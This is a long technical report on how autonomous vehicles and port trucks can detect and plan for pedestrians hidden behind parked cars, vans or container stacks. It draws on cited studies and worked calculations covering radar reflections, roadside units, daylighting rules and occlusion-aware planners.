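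A vehicle can also benefit from knowing that a pedestrian is partly hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues detect this by comparing two estimates of the pedestrian's distance. The first uses the height of the detector's box around the pedestrian, which hardly changes when a car covers her legs. The second uses the nearest surface inside the box, which is the car if one is blocking the view. In one scene, the two estimates were 20.8 m and 13.6 m for an occluded pedestrian, but 10.5 m and 10.7 m for a visible one. Given one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian, the method ranks the occluded one as more hidden about 91% of the time. A planner could use this to allow for a larger error in a partly hidden pedestrian's position. However, the method only works on people the detector has already found.

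### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

A vehicle can confirm a partly hidden person sooner by combining sensors. Lidar's distance measurements help separate a pedestrian from the van in front of her when the two overlap in the camera image, and radar's speed measurements help distinguish a moving leg from the stationary bumper beside it.

imec's *Radar and video*, from a Belgian research centre that develops such systems, gives results for scenes that were dark, occluded and crowded with pedestrians or cyclists. Its combined radar and video system took 411 milliseconds to start tracking, compared with 725 for a camera alone. At 30 km/h, the difference is worth 2.6 m. How the system combined the data mattered a great deal. A version that let each sensor finish its own detections before merging them took 696 milliseconds, hardly better than the camera.

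A second source of data has to add new information to improve detection. When Onyenweaku and colleagues gave a detector a depth map estimated from the same camera image, the detector's accuracy fell. The depth map was least reliable at the edge between the pedestrian and the obstacle, where better information would have helped detection most.

### Tracking someone who disappears

When a pedestrian the vehicle has been tracking walks behind a van, the simplest way to estimate her position is to assume she keeps the same speed and direction. If she stops or turns, the estimate quickly becomes wrong. Two seconds after she disappears, someone who can walk at 2 m/s may be anywhere within 4 m of her last known position, except in the space the van takes up.

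*Perception Beyond the Visible* describes a system that predicts the motion of hidden parts as well as their shape, and reports fewer cases in which it confused two people whose paths crossed. Such a mix-up can lead the system to assign the track of someone walking away from the road to a person about to enter it.

Palffy and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents a possible pedestrian as many guesses about position and speed. At each step, the filter moves every guess forward, compares it with the latest detections and gives more weight to those that fit. Their version also accounts for what the sensors could have detected. It sets the expected number of camera detections per image at one for a person in the open, but only 0.1 for a person behind a parked car.

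An empty image is therefore weaker evidence that nobody is behind the car than that nobody is in the open. If detections follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, five empty images in a row reduce the odds that someone is standing in the open to less than 1% of what they were. Behind the car, the odds are still 61% of what they were (an original calculation from the filter's settings). A tracker that ignores the obstacle would reduce the odds equally in both places, and would rule out a pedestrian behind the car after detecting no one there.

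### Children and darkness

Children are harder to detect than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors and reports a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children. The average gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), the 24 best-performing methods all missed children more often. That paper suggests this is because children cover fewer pixels, appear less often in the training images and move in more varied ways.

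Neither result isolates partly hidden children, for whom the gap may be even wider. An adult's head and shoulders show above a car 1.5 m tall, but the car completely hides a 1.2 m child standing behind it from a camera at the car's height. Methods for detecting partly hidden pedestrians can't help then, because no part of the child is visible. Tests that use only adults leave out these harder cases.

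### Detecting a person who is completely hidden

Radar waves bounce off metal, glass and road surfaces, so an echo can sometimes reach the vehicle indirectly, by passing beneath a parked car or bouncing off the side of another car or a building. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2019) describes using radar reflections from house fronts and parked vehicles to detect moving road users outside the direct line of sight.

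An indirect echo gives the wrong position at first. The radar measures the length of the whole bent path and the direction from which the echo arrives, so it places the person beyond the reflecting surface, like someone seen in a mirror. To correct this, the software has to know where the surface is and reflect the apparent position back across it. Any error in the surface's angle doubles in the reflected path. If the software misjudges a parked car's angle by 5°, the path swings by 10°, and a person 3 m beyond the car appears about half a metre from her true position.

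Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, use a camera to find the surfaces that reflect the radar. Their software identifies the parked vehicles in the image, estimates where each one stands and adjusts the estimate to fit the radar points. It then traces each moving echo back along its reflections. When one person came out from between two parked vehicles, the system located the person 1.4 seconds before any part of them appeared in the front camera and 1.9 seconds before they were fully visible. In another trial, it located a fast walker only half a second before they first came into view.

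These times would be very valuable on a street, but the test was easy. It took place on a purpose-built site with two parked vehicles, and the test vehicle stood 7 m from the centre of the junction. A car at 30 km/h covers 7 m in 0.84 seconds, so it would spend most of its approach further back, where Kim and colleagues say the rear parked vehicle blocks more of the radar's view. The accuracy figures of 81% to 90% are also generous, because a location counts as correct if two squares 1.7 m wide overlap by a fifth, which allows an error of up to 1.1 m along one side. With an error that large, the system might place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is already in the road.

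Palffy and colleagues tested radar from a moving car, using 501 recordings of pedestrians behind parked vehicles. Their system combining radar and camera reached a 50% probability that a pedestrian was present 0.26 seconds earlier, on average, than a camera-only version. At 30 km/h, that leaves an extra 2.2 m for braking, the same distance lost in the worked example by waiting for confirmation. The gain was 0.30 seconds behind cars and 0.12 seconds behind vans, perhaps because the echo has further to travel beneath a van. Only part of the gain came from radar signals passing under the parked vehicle. Some pedestrians were already visible but hard for the camera to detect in harsh light, and the radar was mounted at the front of the car, where it had a slightly better angle past the obstacle.

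This is the more realistic of the two results, and it is much smaller. A quarter of a second helps, but it does not make up for driving too fast for the clearance. The route beneath the obstacle also requires a gap, which Palffy and colleagues note is missing under walls. A container standing on the ground has no gap either. A second stack across the lane could reflect an echo from a worker, although nobody has shown this in these tests.

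Reflections are also weak. Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026), in *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, strengthened them with a panel that steers the radar beam round a corner. The radar detected the movement of a person walking out of sight. This was a controlled experiment at 5.5 GHz, far below the 77 GHz of Kim's car radar, and the method only works at corners where a panel has been installed.

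### Feet, shadows and mirror images

Cameras can also pick up indirect signs of a person. Drivers sometimes notice feet beneath a parked car, and a low camera can do the same. Suppose the parked car is 4.5 m long with 20 cm of space beneath it, and the camera looks along its length from 10 m behind. From a height of 1.5 m, the line of sight under the rear bumper meets the road 1.5 m beyond the bumper, still beneath the car. From a height of 0.5 m, it meets the road 6.7 m beyond the bumper, so the camera can see a 2.2 m deep strip of road in front of the car, where a child might be standing. This original calculation, which ignores wheels and assumes a flat road, suggests that a bumper camera is better than a roof camera for this purpose, although a roof camera is better for nearly everything else.

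A hidden person may cast a visible shadow when the sun or a street lamp is behind them. Even without a clear shadow, someone moving behind a corner slightly changes the light that reaches the ground beside it. *Turning corners into cameras* (2017, cited in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, 2026) showed that a stationary camera can recover people's movements from these changes. Such a faint signal is much harder to isolate from a moving car because the whole image changes between frames. Shadows are also weaker in overcast weather, and a shadow may come from a tree instead of a person.

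Shop windows, polished car doors and convex traffic mirrors can reflect an image of a hidden pedestrian. A detector may well recognise the person, but unless the software identifies the surface as a mirror, it will place the person behind it, for example inside the shop. The correction is the same as for radar, but it is harder for a curved surface such as a car door. A vehicle can sensibly slow down when any of these visual signs appears, but it should never treat their absence as evidence that a space is empty.

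### Why more sensors in the same place add little

Adding sensors does little to help detect a fully hidden pedestrian if the new ones have almost the same line of sight as the old ones. In the earlier container example, a sensor 5 m before the corner covered a strip 40 cm wide behind the stack's edge. A second sensor mounted 30 cm further out would cover 46 cm. At 10 m from the corner, the second sensor would add only 3 cm.

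The sensors' errors also overlap. When only a shoulder shows past the edge of a van, every sensor on the roof can detect only that shoulder, so a person who is hard for one sensor to detect is likely to be hard for the others. If two sensors each missed 27% of largely occluded people independently, both would miss the same person only about 7% of the time. A safety argument that multiplies the miss rates in this way would be far too optimistic.

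A developer can extend a vehicle's view past an obstacle by placing sensors far apart, as on the wide tractor described earlier, or by mounting a radar low enough to use the gap beneath a parked car. Any further view has to come from outside the vehicle, such as from a roadside unit or another vehicle.

### The price of a lower threshold

Lowering the confidence threshold is the easiest way to miss fewer pedestrians. The table shows its effect on three of the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested. Each figure is the share of all pedestrians, occluded or not, that the detector missed.

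| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X, general-purpose | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |

A threshold of zero accepts every box the detector proposes, including many that contain no one. Feifel and colleagues use "ghost" for a false detection with no pedestrian near it. They set each detector's threshold low enough to find as many clearly visible nearby people as it could, then counted the ghosts. The lowest count was 0.48 per image, or about five a second at ten images a second. Finding half-hidden people as well would probably need an even lower threshold and produce more ghosts.

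A car that braked hard for each false detection would be undriveable, and vehicles behind could run into it. Requiring several detections in a row removes the false ones that flicker in and out, but it causes the delay described above and does not remove those that persist. Palffy and colleagues list trees that the camera system misidentifies as people, and stationary objects that seem to move because of errors in the car's estimate of its own motion. Indirect radar echoes are another source. In Kim's trials, a second pedestrian in plain view produced false echoes and also blocked part of the radar's path to the hidden one.

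The trade-off is less severe if the vehicle uses a low detection threshold for easing off and a higher one for an emergency stop. Slowing from 30 to 25 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 7.5 to 5.5 m, which offsets nearly all of the extra 2.2 m the vehicle travels because a hidden pedestrian takes longer to confirm. If the detection is false, driving 50 m at the lower speed takes 1.2 seconds longer.

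## What can roadside sensors, shared data and clearer sightlines add?

A vehicle's own sensors can't detect a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, however low the confidence threshold is, but a camera on a lamp post a few metres further along may have her in full view. A roadside unit is a fixed sensor with a radio that sends vehicles what it detects. Engineers call this kind of communication V2X (vehicle-to-everything), and it can also link one vehicle to another. The van blocks a different area from each sensor's view, so only the places where all those areas overlap stay hidden.

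The extra view from roadside sensors mainly gives the vehicle more time to respond. Automatic braking reduces the risk only once a hazard enters the vehicle's line of sight, as *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) points out, but a roadside unit can start the response earlier.

### From detection to braking

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) divides the total delay into four parts: the time it takes for the unit to turn its sensor data into a position, for the radio to deliver the message, for the software to decide what to do, and for the vehicle to begin to respond.

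Narri, Alanwar and colleagues (2025), in *Situational awareness using set-based estimation and vehicular communication*, give figures for the first two parts from a test track belonging to the Swedish truck maker Scania. Processing took about 200 milliseconds and the radio link about 20. The sensors took ten measurements a second, so a pedestrian who appeared just after one measurement could go undetected for another 100 milliseconds. Sending the data to a remote server adds little more. *CADET* (2026), a platform for testing connected vehicles, allows 30 milliseconds for this, and a car at 20 mph (32 km/h) travels 27 cm in that time.

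A roadside unit can greatly raise the speed limit for a blind edge, even if its message adds a short delay. The earlier limit was 10 km/h for a car on a dry road with 1 m of clearance. Suppose a roadside unit detects the pedestrian when she is still 3 m from the car's path, but the message lengthens the response delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The limit rises to 50 km/h. If the unit first detects her at 2 m, the limit is 25 km/h. These are original calculations, and they assume that the unit never misses her.

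### A region that must contain the pedestrian

Narri and colleagues studied a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing where a parked vehicle hides part of the pavement. A roadside unit and an oncoming connected vehicle can both detect a pedestrian there. Every sensor has some error, so their measurements will not agree exactly, and the method therefore treats each one as a region that contains the pedestrian.

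For each sensor, the software takes the region from the previous step and enlarges it by the furthest the pedestrian could have moved since. It then keeps only the part that overlaps the new measurement:

*C*ₜ = (*C*ₜ₋₁ enlarged by possible movement) ∩ *M*ₜ

Here *C*ₜ is the region at time *t*, *M*ₜ is the measurement and ∩ means overlap. If a sensor delivers no measurement, its region keeps growing. Finally, the software takes the overlap of all the sensors' regions. If one sensor places the pedestrian 2.0 to 3.0 m from the lane and another places her 2.6 to 3.8 m away, she must be between 2.6 and 3.0 m from it. The planner can then check whether any position in the combined region conflicts with the vehicle's path.

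The regions are constrained zonotopes, convex shapes described in a way that makes enlarging and intersecting them fast enough to do on the vehicle.

The guarantee holds only if each sensor's error stays within its stated limit and the pedestrian moves no faster than the model allows. Narri and colleagues also assume that there are no false detections and only one pedestrian. If two sensors detect two different people standing close together, the regions might overlap in a small area that contains neither of them. If the regions don't overlap at all, the software can detect that something is wrong, but the paper leaves the response to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

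The researchers simulated the crossing with and without a pedestrian, and with and without shared data:

| | Vehicle's own sensors only | With data from both other sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind the parked vehicle | Stops after 14.03 s, about 15 m from her | Stops after 15.48 s, about 5 m from her |
| Nobody there | Stops anyway | Keeps its speed |

The shared data spared the vehicle an unnecessary stop. The vehicle would have avoided a collision even without it, because its designers had programmed it to stop whenever it could not guarantee safety. Shared data might make a less cautious vehicle safer, but this simulation did not include one.

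On the Scania track, a real pedestrian stood behind a parked vehicle, where the approaching vehicle's lidars and radars couldn't detect her. The roadside unit's messages gave the vehicle a region where she might be, and adding the connected vehicle's data narrowed that region. The results don't show how much earlier a vehicle would have braked, because they concern only the pedestrian's position.

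The researchers enlarged the measurement regions to allow for the 200 milliseconds of processing but ignored the radio delay. Someone walking at 2 m/s moves 4 cm in 20 milliseconds, so the omission hardly matters on an open track where the radio reached more than a kilometre. Buildings and heavy radio traffic could make the delay longer, and then the guarantee would need to account for it.

### Sharing the empty space

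A vehicle warned about one hidden pedestrian still doesn't know whether other hidden spaces are empty, so a cautious planner has to slow down for those too. *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a roadside unit that sends the vehicle a map of the areas it has observed to be empty. The vehicle treats everywhere else as possibly occupied and can go faster past the spaces confirmed empty.

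Such a confirmation starts to go out of date at once, since people may walk in from outside the observed area. The vehicle uses the message's time stamp to calculate its age, then enlarges the possibly occupied area by the distance a hidden road user could have covered in that time. (The enlarged area is a reachable set, which the next section explains.)

During a delay of 0.2 seconds, a pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s may move up to 40 cm in any direction. If the roadside unit had located her within a circle of radius 0.5 m, the radius grows to 0.9 m and the area more than triples. If the edge of the circle was 1.5 m from the car's path, it is now 1.1 m away. In the same time, someone running at 2.8 m/s could move 56 cm, and a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 m.

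The same delay matters much less when the unit reports a large empty space. Suppose it confirms that nobody is within 6 m of the car's path beside a van. After 0.2 seconds, a walker could be no closer than 5.6 m and would need at least another 2.8 seconds to reach the path. A car at 30 km/h covers 23 m in that time, enough to pass the van. For someone running at 2.8 m/s, the figures are 1.9 seconds and 16 m. These are original calculations, and a vehicle would have to use the running speed to allow for children who run.

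Nyberg and colleagues simulated a left turn at a junction in the German town of Fürstenfeldbruck, where a building and a passing car blocked the view. The vehicle stopped completely when it had neither shared roadside data nor memory of its earlier observations. Roadside data alone made no difference, because the passing car hid the same lane from both sensors. Memory alone prevented the stop, but the vehicle still slowed down for the building. The vehicle kept its target speed throughout when it had both roadside data and memory.

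Memory helped because the software assumed that hidden vehicles travel in the direction of their lane and at no more than 120% of the speed limit. If the road behind the passing car had just been empty, another vehicle could have got there only by driving the wrong way. Pedestrians can turn round at any time, so this reasoning does not apply to them, and the tests did not include a hidden pedestrian.

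The team also tested the method with three trucks on Scania's track. One truck was turning right at a T-junction and had to swing into the opposite lane. A construction truck hid part of that lane from both the turning truck and a parked truck acting as the roadside unit. The software correctly determined that the hidden part was still empty. It continued to work despite several lost messages, but it had to treat the far end of the lane as possibly occupied because no recent message covered it.

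Sending a map of empty space takes more data than sending positions. The European message format allows 1,343 bytes per message, so the researchers divided each map into 64 polygons and sent it in two messages. Messages in the study by Narri and colleagues averaged 100 bytes.

### When the message is missing, late or wrong

In the simulation by Narri and colleagues, the vehicle kept its speed when neither of the other sensors reported a pedestrian. It would also have received no reports if both sensors had broken down, so a vehicle must never treat a lack of reports as proof that the road is empty. Under the method of Nyberg and colleagues, a lack of reports eventually makes the vehicle slow down. As the last confirmation gets older, the area that could be occupied grows, until the vehicle has to slow down as if the roadside unit did not exist.

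In the safer design, the vehicle's own view sets its speed, and a recent confirmation that a hidden space is empty can raise it. This design also works on the many streets with no equipment, where a missing roadside unit adds only a few seconds of travel time. If a developer instead sets a higher speed on the assumption that units will report any danger, every gap in coverage becomes a hazard.

A vehicle can handle a late message if its clock agrees with the sender's, but if the clocks differ by half a second, an old message may look new and a pedestrian could be a metre from her predicted position.

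Errors in position can be as large. A sender converts what it detects into map coordinates, and if its heading estimate is off by 1°, it places an object 50 m away almost 0.9 m from its true position. Nyberg and colleagues warn that this could be a serious problem when the sender is a moving vehicle. Installers can measure a fixed unit's position and direction carefully once, which is a good reason to prefer fixed units at known blind spots.

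False data is harder to deal with. A false report of a pedestrian causes needless braking, while a false report of an empty space could get someone killed. Nyberg and colleagues assume that every report of empty space is correct. A digital signature can confirm which unit sent a message, but not whether that unit's camera was working. The vehicle's own detection of a person should override a report of empty space, and the vehicle should not ignore a reported pedestrian just because its own sensors can't detect her.

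Roadside units have blind spots too. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme. When a car turned across a cyclist's path, individual roadside units prevented between 0% and 25% of accidents, compared with 33% for the car's own sensors. The units' cameras faced the incoming roads and the middle of the junction, and the conflict began largely outside their view. In another cyclist scenario, all the units combined prevented up to about 95% of accidents. When a pedestrian walked along the road directly ahead of the car, the car's sensors prevented every accident and the units prevented at most 60%. Roadside units are therefore most useful when they are placed to cover a particular blind spot.

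### Keeping parked cars away from crosswalks

Removing the obstacle requires no radio and helps every road user, including pedestrians checking for traffic. One way to do this is to ban parking beside a crosswalk, which road authorities call "daylighting".

The next table shows how it changes the view. It assumes a sensor at the front of a car, passing 2 m from the sides of the parked cars, and a pedestrian 1 m from drawing level with those sides. The last two columns give the highest speed from which the car could stop in time on a dry road with a delay of 0.3 or 1 second. All the figures are original calculations from the earlier formulas.

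| Clear space before the crosswalk | Pedestrian visible from | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 m | 17 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 5 m (French rule) | 15 m | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 20 feet, or 6.1 m (Californian rule) | 18 m | 51 km/h | 38 km/h |

California has banned parking within 20 feet of the approach side of any crosswalk since January 2025, or 15 feet where the sidewalk extends into the road, according to City of Pomona's *AB 413*. The California Assembly's *Assembly Floor Analysis* (2025) cites a 2022 count of 43 states that already restricted parking near crosswalks. New York State has a 20-foot rule, but New York City is exempt.

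French law forbids parking spaces on the road within 5 m before a pedestrian crossing, except for bicycles and similar small vehicles. Authorities have until 31 December 2026 to comply, according to Préfecture de la Mayenne's *Neutralisation du stationnement motorisé dans les 5 m en amont du passage*. Drivers who park there risk a €135 fine, according to Lilley (2026), in *French authorities race to remove thousands of parking spots by year-end deadline*. Paris is far behind schedule. Caradisiac's *Sécurité routière à Paris* (2026) reports that the work there covers 4,700 spaces and costs more than €17 million, or about €3,600 per space. Small towns are struggling too, and in July 2026 Allemand asked what help the government would give them with the costs, in the parliamentary question *Accompagnement des communes dans la sécurisation des passages piétons*.

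The evidence that these bans reduce injuries is weaker than the geometry suggests. *Daylighting and Street Safety* (2025), from New York City's transport department, compared injuries before and after daylighting at 756 intersections, using nearby intersections as a control. Where the city had added physical barriers such as posts or planters, a pedestrian was injured every 3.4 years on average, compared with an estimated 2.3 years without them, or about 32% fewer injuries. Signs alone had no statistically significant benefit.

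Extending the pavement into the parking lane appeared to work better still. Pedestrian injuries were about 70% less frequent, at one every 4.7 years compared with an estimated one every 1.4 years. But an older evaluation in the same report found only 16.5% fewer pedestrian injuries after such extensions, so the larger figure should be read with caution.

NYC DOT also looked at 7,558 intersections where a fire hydrant or bus stop already kept parking away from a corner. Injury rates there were 30% higher than at other intersections nearby. The department suggests that an open corner lets drivers turn faster and makes them feel safer than they are. This is possible, and would explain why posts help, since they narrow the turn as well as keep parked cars out. It would also mean that the better view does not account for all of the 32% reduction.

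The hydrant comparison is poor evidence against daylighting. Streetsblog NYC's *Bad data alert council tears apart DOT daylighting study* (2025) reports that City Council staff objected that cars often park at hydrants anyway and that bus stops attract more pedestrians. The department could not tell whether the crashes had happened at the cleared corner or whether a car had been parked there illegally. Duggan's *Let There Be Light* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the department announced a new, larger study of bans that rely on signs alone.

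San Francisco had a better result when it used paint to clear sightlines at 80 intersections in its Tenderloin district. Collisions then fell by 14%, though NYC DOT found no data on injuries there.

Driverless cars might also reduce the safety benefit of removing parked cars, because a car whose planner sets speed according to clearance will speed up once they are gone. A road authority that wants fewer injuries, and not just faster traffic, would have to keep the speed limit low after clearing the view.

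### Barriers, stacks and mirrors in a port

The most reliable remedy in a port is to keep people out of the lanes. HSE's *Separating pedestrians and vehicles* calls for separate roadways and footpaths wherever possible. British law also requires vehicle routes to be far enough from the doors and gates that pedestrians use, which prevents someone from walking out of a building into a truck's path. Port Technology's *Improving pedestrian safety in container ports and terminals* describes separation as a passive control because it manages the risk without further action from anyone.

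However, the separation has to be adjusted as cargo moves. Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, warns that port layouts can change regularly. A new stack may block the view from a footpath that was clear last week. Where workers must enter a high-risk area, HSENI advises extra controls and clear instructions for everyone passing through.

If a crossing has to stay, the operator can move the stacks. With the same distances as in the parking table, moving a stack from 1 m to 5 m short of the crossing lets a truck detect the worker from 15 m away instead of 3 m. On a wet surface, the truck could then stop in time from 37 km/h instead of 14 km/h. Moving the stack sideways also helps, because the truck's strict limit rises steeply with clearance. These are calculations, and nobody appears to have measured how much either change reduces accidents in working ports.

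A convex mirror at a corner is cheap and can show a driver or a worker what is coming, but it shrinks the image, so it may help people more than it helps a driverless truck. Suppose the mirror has a radius of curvature of 3 m, the worker stands 10 m from it and the truck is 15 m from it. With the camera resolution behind the earlier CityPersons figures, the worker's reflection would be about 33 pixels tall (an original calculation). The usual benchmark excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall.

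A port operator has powers that a city lacks. DFT's *visitor rule book* (2022), from a port terminal, sets a speed limit of 20 km/h and bars visitors from the container stacking areas. By the earlier formula, even that limit is low enough for a truck on a wet surface only if the clearance is at least 1.9 m. An operator can also fit every truck with a radio and require workers to wear tags. But outsiders still come in, and a system that tracks only tags would miss anyone who hasn't been given one. OSHA wants terminal safety programmes to cover ships' crews and visiting truck drivers as well as staff.

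On a public street, nobody can keep children off the pavement or make every pedestrian carry a transmitter, and a delivery van can create a new blind spot in a minute. When a roadside unit breaks, a port can stop all its trucks in the affected area until someone has checked the unit. A city that did the same would have to close a street whenever a camera failed, so vehicles there should instead slow to a speed that is safe for what their own sensors can see.

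## How does a vehicle plan for people it cannot see?

On a street without roadside units, a vehicle approaching a parked van has only its own sensors, which cannot detect a person hidden behind the van. If the planner receives only a list of detected objects, that list is the same whether or not someone is there. The vehicle then drives past as if the hidden space were empty, and if a pedestrian steps out, it can only brake.

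To avoid this error, the planner needs a record of which areas the sensors could observe as well as what they detected. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) uses a grid that covers the road up to 70 m ahead and 8 m to each side, with three tiles per metre. Each tile is occupied, unoccupied or unobservable. Software can fill in such a grid by tracing rays outward from the sensor. The tiles a ray crosses are unoccupied, the tile where it stops is occupied, and the tiles beyond that are unobservable.

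Planners differ mainly in how they treat areas the vehicle cannot see. Some assume that someone is there, and others estimate how likely that is.

### Assuming the worst

A phantom is a hypothetical road user whom the planner assumes might be in an area it cannot see. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, use phantoms to check each planned path in four steps:

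1. The software finds the edges of the visible area and keeps those from which a hidden road user could reach the car's path.
2. It places a phantom on each of these edges. The phantom has no single position or speed. It may be anywhere along the edge, travelling at anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit.
3. It calculates the phantom's reachable set, which is every position the phantom could occupy by a given time under stated limits on speed and acceleration.
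4. It tests a path made up of a tenth of a second of normal driving followed by braking to a stop. The car may follow this path only if it stays clear of every reachable set. If no new path passes the test, the car carries out the stop that passed in the previous round.

The car therefore starts with a safe stop available and never drives on for another tenth of a second without confirming the next one.

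For a vehicle travelling at speed *v* that can accelerate at up to *a* in any direction, the reachable set at time *t* lies within a circle of radius ½*at*², centred *vt* ahead of the starting point. Because the phantom's speed is unknown, the software must cover the circles for all possible speeds, which form a long band. It then removes the parts the phantom could reach only by leaving its lane.

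A pedestrian can set off in any direction, so after time *t* her reachable set is roughly a circle of radius *ut*, where *u* is her top speed. Orzechowski and colleagues' car needs 2.25 seconds to stop from 9 m/s (32 km/h) when braking at 4 m/s². In that time, someone walking at 2 m/s could cover 4.5 m. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve both the stopping time and the distance the pedestrian could cover (an original calculation). A planner limited to gentle braking therefore has to allow for a larger reachable set and slow down more often. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise.

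In one simulation, a car joins a main road at a T-junction where a container hides traffic from one side until the car is about 2 m from the lane. Without phantoms, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, detected an oncoming vehicle and braked too late. With phantoms, it slowed early and stopped to give way. If the road had been clear, it could have joined after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h). All the phantoms in these tests were vehicles, which are easier to plan for than pedestrians because they mostly keep to lanes.

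### Phantom pedestrians in a parking garage

vom Dorff, Kneissl and Fränzle (2021), in *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments*, applied the worst-case idea to pedestrians. Their software divides the map of a real parking garage into half-metre cells and marks every cell the car cannot see as occupied by a pedestrian. It then spreads these phantoms outward at an assumed walking speed for a set time, called the horizon. The planner must keep the car within the remaining area, and every path must end in a full stop.

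The table shows the results of two simulated trials. In the first, the car drove past parked cars and several visible pedestrians. In the second, it pulled out of a parking space between other cars. "Safe" means the car stayed out of the area a hidden pedestrian could reach. A minor conflict means up to 10% of the car's outline entered that area, "critical" means up to 50%, and "hazardous" means more than 50%.

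| Trial and horizon | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through, 1.0 s | safe | safe | safe | minor conflict |
| Driving through, 1.5 s | safe | safe | minor conflict | critical |
| Driving through, 2.0 s | safe | minor conflict | critical | hazardous |
| Driving through, 2.5 s | minor conflict | critical | hazardous | hazardous |
| Pulling out, 1.0 s | safe | safe | safe | safe |
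| Pulling out, 1.5 s | safe | safe | safe | hazardous |
| Pulling out, 2.0 s | safe | safe | hazardous | hazardous |
| Pulling out, 2.5 s | safe | critical | hazardous | hazardous |

The results depend almost entirely on the distance a phantom can cover, which is its walking speed multiplied by the horizon. When the car pulled out, every combination up to 2.25 m was safe, 2.5 m was critical and 3 m or more was hazardous. The drive through the garage followed a similar pattern, with one small exception. When phantoms can cover more than 2 or 3 m, they fill so much of the garage that the planner cannot find a clear path.

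A short horizon makes the results in the table look better, but the horizon must be long enough for the car to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² from the car's top speed of 20 km/h takes 0.8 seconds. A one-second horizon therefore leaves only 0.2 seconds for the response delay, while a 1.5-second horizon leaves a more realistic 0.7 seconds. With the 1.5-second horizon, the drive through the garage was fully safe only for pedestrians moving at up to 1 m/s, which is slower than most people walk.

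The planner also treated the car as a single point at its centre, which partly explains why the car's body entered the forbidden area. The design includes a monitor that rejects such paths, but the trials evidently ran without this check.

vom Dorff and colleagues add another limit: no phantom moves faster than the car itself. They consider it unreasonable to plan for a pedestrian who hits the car at a higher speed than the car is travelling. This resembles the Mobileye condition on responsibility described earlier. It also helps the car to keep moving, because the phantoms slow down whenever the car does. But a child running at 2.8 m/s does not slow down because a car is creeping along at 1 m/s.

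### Estimating whether someone is there

A probabilistic planner keeps a running estimate, called a belief, of how likely it is that someone is in the hidden area. Each new sensor reading changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if someone is there) ÷ (chance of it if nobody is)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is standing behind a van. If the car then sees half of that space and detects nobody, the chance falls to 5.3%. If it sees 90% of the space and still detects nobody, the chance falls to 1.1%. These calculations, made for this report, assume that the person could be anywhere in the space and that the detector never misses anyone in view. If it missed 27% of people, as the camera detector did for largely occluded pedestrians, the last figure would be 3.7%.

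The planner then chooses the speed with the best expected result. In Thornton's simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk hidden by a large parked vehicle. The planner can choose a full stop, full speed or any 10% step between them. It gains 100 points for finishing the route, loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and loses 5 for exceeding 6 m/s (22 km/h) when it can't see a pedestrian. Delay has no direct penalty, but it postpones the reward for finishing.

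Thornton compared this planner with two others. The baseline drove more slowly when more tiles were unobservable. The all-seeing planner always had the pedestrian's position, which no real car does.

| Planner | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slows, speeds up again and narrowly misses the pedestrian at 7.8 s | Stops at the crosswalk |
| All-seeing | Yields, and is still waiting at 15 s | Yields in the same way |
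| Proposed | Slows to about 2 m/s and is stuck behind the parked vehicle at 12 s | Barely gets round the vehicle, then stops |

The baseline fails because it sets the car's speed by the number of hidden tiles, regardless of where they are. As the car comes alongside the obstacle, fewer tiles are hidden, so the car speeds up even though the pedestrian is standing in a tile that is still hidden.

The proposed planner got stuck because the steering software plans a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds, and at 2 m/s that distance was too short for a path round the parked vehicle. The planner's mathematical shortcut may also have contributed. It assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it assigns no value to creeping forward for a better view. The study ran each case only once, so it illustrates how these planners can fail but not how often.

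More recent planners also estimate what a hidden pedestrian intends to do. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, track several possible intentions at once with a particle filter, the method that Palffy and colleagues used for detection. In simulation, their planner had fewer collisions than reactive, rule-based or reinforcement-learning planners.

### Setting a tolerated risk

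*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* gives the planner a fixed limit on risk. Software simulates many runs from each combination of position and speed and records the share that end without a collision. The car drives normally while that share is above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. If the share falls below the threshold, the car must change its speed to raise it again.

The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with pedestrians who walked out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. The table gives the share of 50 runs that had no collision and the travel time, for three starting distances and speeds.

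| Planner | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk limit | 98%, 27 s | 98%, 24 s | 100%, 11 s |
| Brakes at any risk | 100%, 55 s | 98%, 31 s | 98%, 23 s |
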